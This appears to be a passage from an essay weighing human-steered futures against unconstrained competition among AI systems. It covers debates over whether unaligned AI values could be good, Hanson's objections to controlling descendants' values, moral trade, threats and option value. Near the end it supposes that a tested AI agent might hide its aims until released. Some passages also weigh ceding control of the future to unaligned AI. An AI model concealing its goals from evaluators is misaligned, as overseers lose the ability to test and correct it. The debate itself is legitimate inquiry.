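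Barnett asked whether this was also a reason to fear our grandchildren. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, so a new generation of humans might abandon it. Rohin replied that future humans will share much more of our background than AI systems will. Barnett also suspected that utilitarianism might be simple enough for many kinds of minds to think of, just as many civilisations might think of building pyramids. Rohin thought it depended on more than simplicity. Humans feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and he wasn't confident that AI systems would feel any of these.

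The toy model favours humans so strongly because it makes good values rare. If 100,000 of the million sets instead led to about equally good futures, and a tenth of the sets humans hold were among them, good values would have a tenth of the influence in the human future and the same expected influence in the AI future. Barnett and Rohin therefore disagree partly about how rare good values are, and partly about whether AI values would resemble a random draw.

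Ryan guessed that control by other humans would preserve 5 to 20 per cent of the value he cared about, and control by unaligned AI 1 to 5 per cent. By these estimates, human control is four times as good in the optimistic case and five times as good in the pessimistic one, but it would still lose at least 80 per cent of the value.

They also meant different things by "unaligned". Barnett meant AI systems that resemble human employees, who don't share all their employer's aims but are usually docile and fit into the surrounding culture. He expected developers to train AI systems to be pleasant and useful even if every alignment researcher resigned. Rohin said he might well agree about such systems, but would call them a fairly successful attempt at alignment. They were closer on whether alignment work was harmful on total utilitarian grounds. Barnett thought there was at least a 30 per cent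 chance that it was, and Rohin agreed that it plausibly was.

Barnett's argument is least reassuring about unconstrained competition. The AI employees he describes learn human concepts from human data, and they are agreeable because people prefer agreeable systems. Once agents design their own successors and trade mainly with one another, both influences may disappear. Even if the first unaligned systems were as good as humans, competition could change what their successors wanted.

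Forethought considers three possibilities for who would agree about what is good after careful reflection: almost nobody, humans but not AI systems or aliens, or many humans, AI systems and aliens. Only the second gives humans as a species a clear advantage, and Forethought finds it less plausible than the other two. If only a few possible futures are highly valuable, shared human preferences leave too much undecided for people to agree on which ones. Agreement would have to come from something outside human nature, such as the strength of the arguments, and that could lead an AI system to the same conclusion.

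The third possibility would help most in a world that gave AI systems time to reflect and let them act on their conclusions. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that people have aligned and tested. The systems' values would change as they reflected. This would still be a steered future, although present human values would not be permanent. Under unconstrained competition, a system that spent a century on ethics would probably lose to one that spent it on engineering.

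### What control over descendants requires

Robin Hanson objects to the whole project of choosing our descendants' values. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* reproduces his reply to a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wanted to slow AI progress until someone could build AI with stable and desirable goals. Hanson sees their fear as an old conflict between generations, and thinks it makes little difference whether the younger generation is human or machine. Human power has grown faster over history, and values have changed faster with it, so people who live through more change have to share the world with younger people who are more powerful and want different things.

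Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success, but Hanson says that "value totalitarians" want much more. They would limit the growth of our descendants' abilities in order to control our descendants' values, much as political totalitarians sacrifice economic growth to control society. To achieve this, every team building AI would have to agree on good values, or the first successful team would have to stop all the others. Hanson doubts that this is feasible and distrusts the concentration of power it would need. He also says that people are often revolted by the idea of brainwashing children until they can't question what they learned. He still accepts that the value totalitarians' proposal deserves consideration.

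In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett also compares AI systems to children. He would give unaligned systems legal rights and some control of the future, as he would human children who didn't share his values. He considers it largely arbitrary to favour "human values" over "AI values".

The person who posted Hanson's reply answered that calling a computer virus our descendant would not oblige us to treat it like a child. Developers also determine an AI system's values, whether or not they think about them. If one method produces a friendly system and an easier one produces a hostile system, choosing the easier method does not show the system more respect. This is a good answer to the charge of brainwashing, but it does not address Hanson's concern about power. A government that could stop every hostile AI project would be dangerous even if it was right to stop them.

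Limiting competition permanently could require even more power than Hanson describes, because a single launch of an agent with locust-like values might restart the race. Suppose a civilisation has a million settlements, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of launching such an agent unnoticed. A launch would then happen about once every thousand years. To have even odds of going a million years without one, the civilisation would have to cut each settlement's yearly risk to less than one in a trillion. That could mean monitoring every factory able to build a probe, and perhaps every mind able to design one.

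Inspectors would also make mistakes. Suppose one new mind in a million has locust-like values, and inspectors detect 99 per cent of these minds but wrongly condemn one per cent of harmless ones. They would condemn about 10,000 harmless minds for each dangerous one they caught. The most unfamiliar minds would probably arouse the most suspicion, and they are also the most likely to contain goods that humans have not thought of. A civilisation that banned all unfamiliar minds would be safer, but it might stagnate. A ruler who decided what counted as locust-like could also use the inspections against political opponents.

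How much control a civilisation needs depends partly on whether space favours defenders. If a few well-defended settlements could hold off a locust that appeared late, the civilisation could tolerate some failures and inspect less. If attackers had the advantage, one failure might destroy it, and its rulers would have a stronger case for intrusive surveillance.

Hanson also thinks people who plan for the distant future are wrong to assume they can overrule competition. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, he points out that someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can make art and ignore work, food and even water, but someone planning for a decade has to earn a living and keep their friends. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the year but may not last for decades. He concludes that people who care about the long run should think harder about which groups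 will compete and how to win.

A commenter replied that if competition is very strong, the world may end up the same whatever people do now, so people should concentrate on cases where competition is weak enough for their choices to matter. This is a sensible way to decide where to direct effort, but it doesn't make weak competition more likely. If steering has only a one per cent chance of being possible, a plan that relies on it will still fail 99 times out of 100.

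Hanson predicts that our descendants will give much more weight to the distant future than we do. Forethought considers whether this could benefit altruists, who have a reason to save more because their wealth can help others later. Over many generations, savers would come to own most of the world's wealth without persuading or attacking anyone. But patient agents can have any goal, including building monuments to themselves, so patience alone does not make the winners good.

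### Trade and threats

MacAskill's estimate that the future will achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its possible value, if humanity survives, is an average over steered and unsteered futures. Suppose the average is 7.5 per cent, competition shapes 30 per cent of the futures in which humanity survives, and those futures achieve 1 per cent of their possible value. The steered futures must then achieve about 10 per cent on average, which is ten times as much as under competition but still only a tenth of what was possible.

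One reason the estimate is not lower is *moral trade*, in which people with different moral aims make an exchange that each thinks improves the world. In Forethought's simplest example of how trade can help a minority, a rich collector wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he can get most of the coins because few other people want them as much as he does.

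Most people might be satisfied with a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way. A small group of total utilitarians could let them have it in return for the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. People with different values can also sometimes share the same resources. For example, hedonists who care only about bliss and a group that cares mainly about wisdom might create beings that are both blissful and wise.

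Trade helps much less if several groups want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both value worship but worship different gods. Nobody can worship both gods at once, so each might gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than with the other.

Forethought guesses, very roughly, that altruists will be about ten times as common among people who want unlimited resources as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred is an altruist, altruists would make up about a tenth of those bidding for distant galaxies. If all bidders were equally wealthy, altruists might get a tenth of these galaxies. Even that would produce a tenth of the possible value only if the altruists all agreed about what was best and were right.

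Threats could destroy much of this value. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a vast number of them unless he hands over some of his wealth. If Bob gives in, he has less to spend on anything good, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. People with good values may lose repeatedly, because they would be less willing to make such threats.

Threats that are carried out could cancel everything gained from trade, even if they use only a small share of resources. Suppose altruists use a tenth of all resources in the best possible way, and nobody else produces anything of value. If others use two per cent of resources to carry out threats, and each unit they use does five times as much harm as a unit used by the altruists does good, the total value is zero.

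Unconstrained competition would allow both trade and threats. It gives no general protection against threats, and agents that care about others have the most to lose from them. Trade would help good agents only while they had something to trade, and those that had already lost their galaxies to locusts would have little to offer to get them back.

Steering might not solve the problem either. Forethought is unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented destructive threats, or whether it would last. If one ruler owned everything, there would be no trade, and the result would depend on that ruler's values. A democratic majority could also ban something that a minority valued enormously, even if the majority itself cared little about it. Moral trade would probably do best in a world with many independent owners and effective laws against extortion. People there would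 choose the rules deliberately but let owners decide how to use most resources.

### Keeping the option open

Christiano argues that aligned AI has *option value*, the benefit of being able to choose later, after learning more. Caleb, a commenter on Barnett's essay, made the same point. People can still release unaligned AI systems later if they discover that some would use the universe well, but they may have no power left to stop systems that turn out to be bad after release.

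Suppose, for illustration, that steering is worth 4 units, and competition has a 30 per cent chance of being worth 8 and a 70 per cent chance of being worth nothing. Starting with competition is worth 2.4 units on average. If people steer first and choose after learning how good competition would be, they have a 30 per cent chance of getting 8 units and a 70 per cent chance of getting 4, or 5.2 on average. The ability to choose later adds 1.2 units to the value of steering, even though competition is probably worthless.

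The example assumes that whoever is in charge will investigate the matter and act on the answer. Ryan, explaining Barnett's position, said that keeping humans in control preserves option value only to the extent that they will make reasonable choices. If they would spend everything on themselves regardless of what they learned, the option would be worth nothing. Barnett also objected that delay is not neutral, because the people who postpone advanced AI will die and another generation with its own values will replace them.

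Steering can also close off options. Forethought worries about early *lock-in*, in which the people making the most important decisions can no longer bring about a great future even if they try. Suppose that an attempt to steer in the example might end in a permanent regime worth nothing. Steering first is still better than starting with competition unless the chance of that outcome exceeds about 54 per cent. If the regime would instead be a tyranny worth minus 10 units, the threshold falls to about 18 per cent.

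The comparison also depends on how hard it would be to end competition. A winning coalition might ban further fighting, but competition would already have influenced what its members wanted. In space, even a government with excellent values would have trouble undoing earlier decisions, because a probe launched at nearly the speed of light would stay ahead of anyone sent to recall it.

A government that wanted to keep the option of competition would have to be strong enough to prevent an unauthorised race and still be able to change its own rules. These aims conflict. AI enforcers with fixed instructions would be good at stopping locusts, but might also stop later generations from relaxing the rules. If the rules expired after a thousand years, later generations could choose again, but a patient locust could behave well until then and expand afterwards.

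Such a government could try competition on a small scale first. As in Christiano's thought experiment, it might run many competing societies inside sealed simulations and examine what they produced. If one of them developed an unfamiliar kind of value, people could try to preserve it without releasing the agents that had won. But the experiments could create a great deal of suffering, and an intelligent agent that suspected it was being tested might hide its aims until someone let it out.
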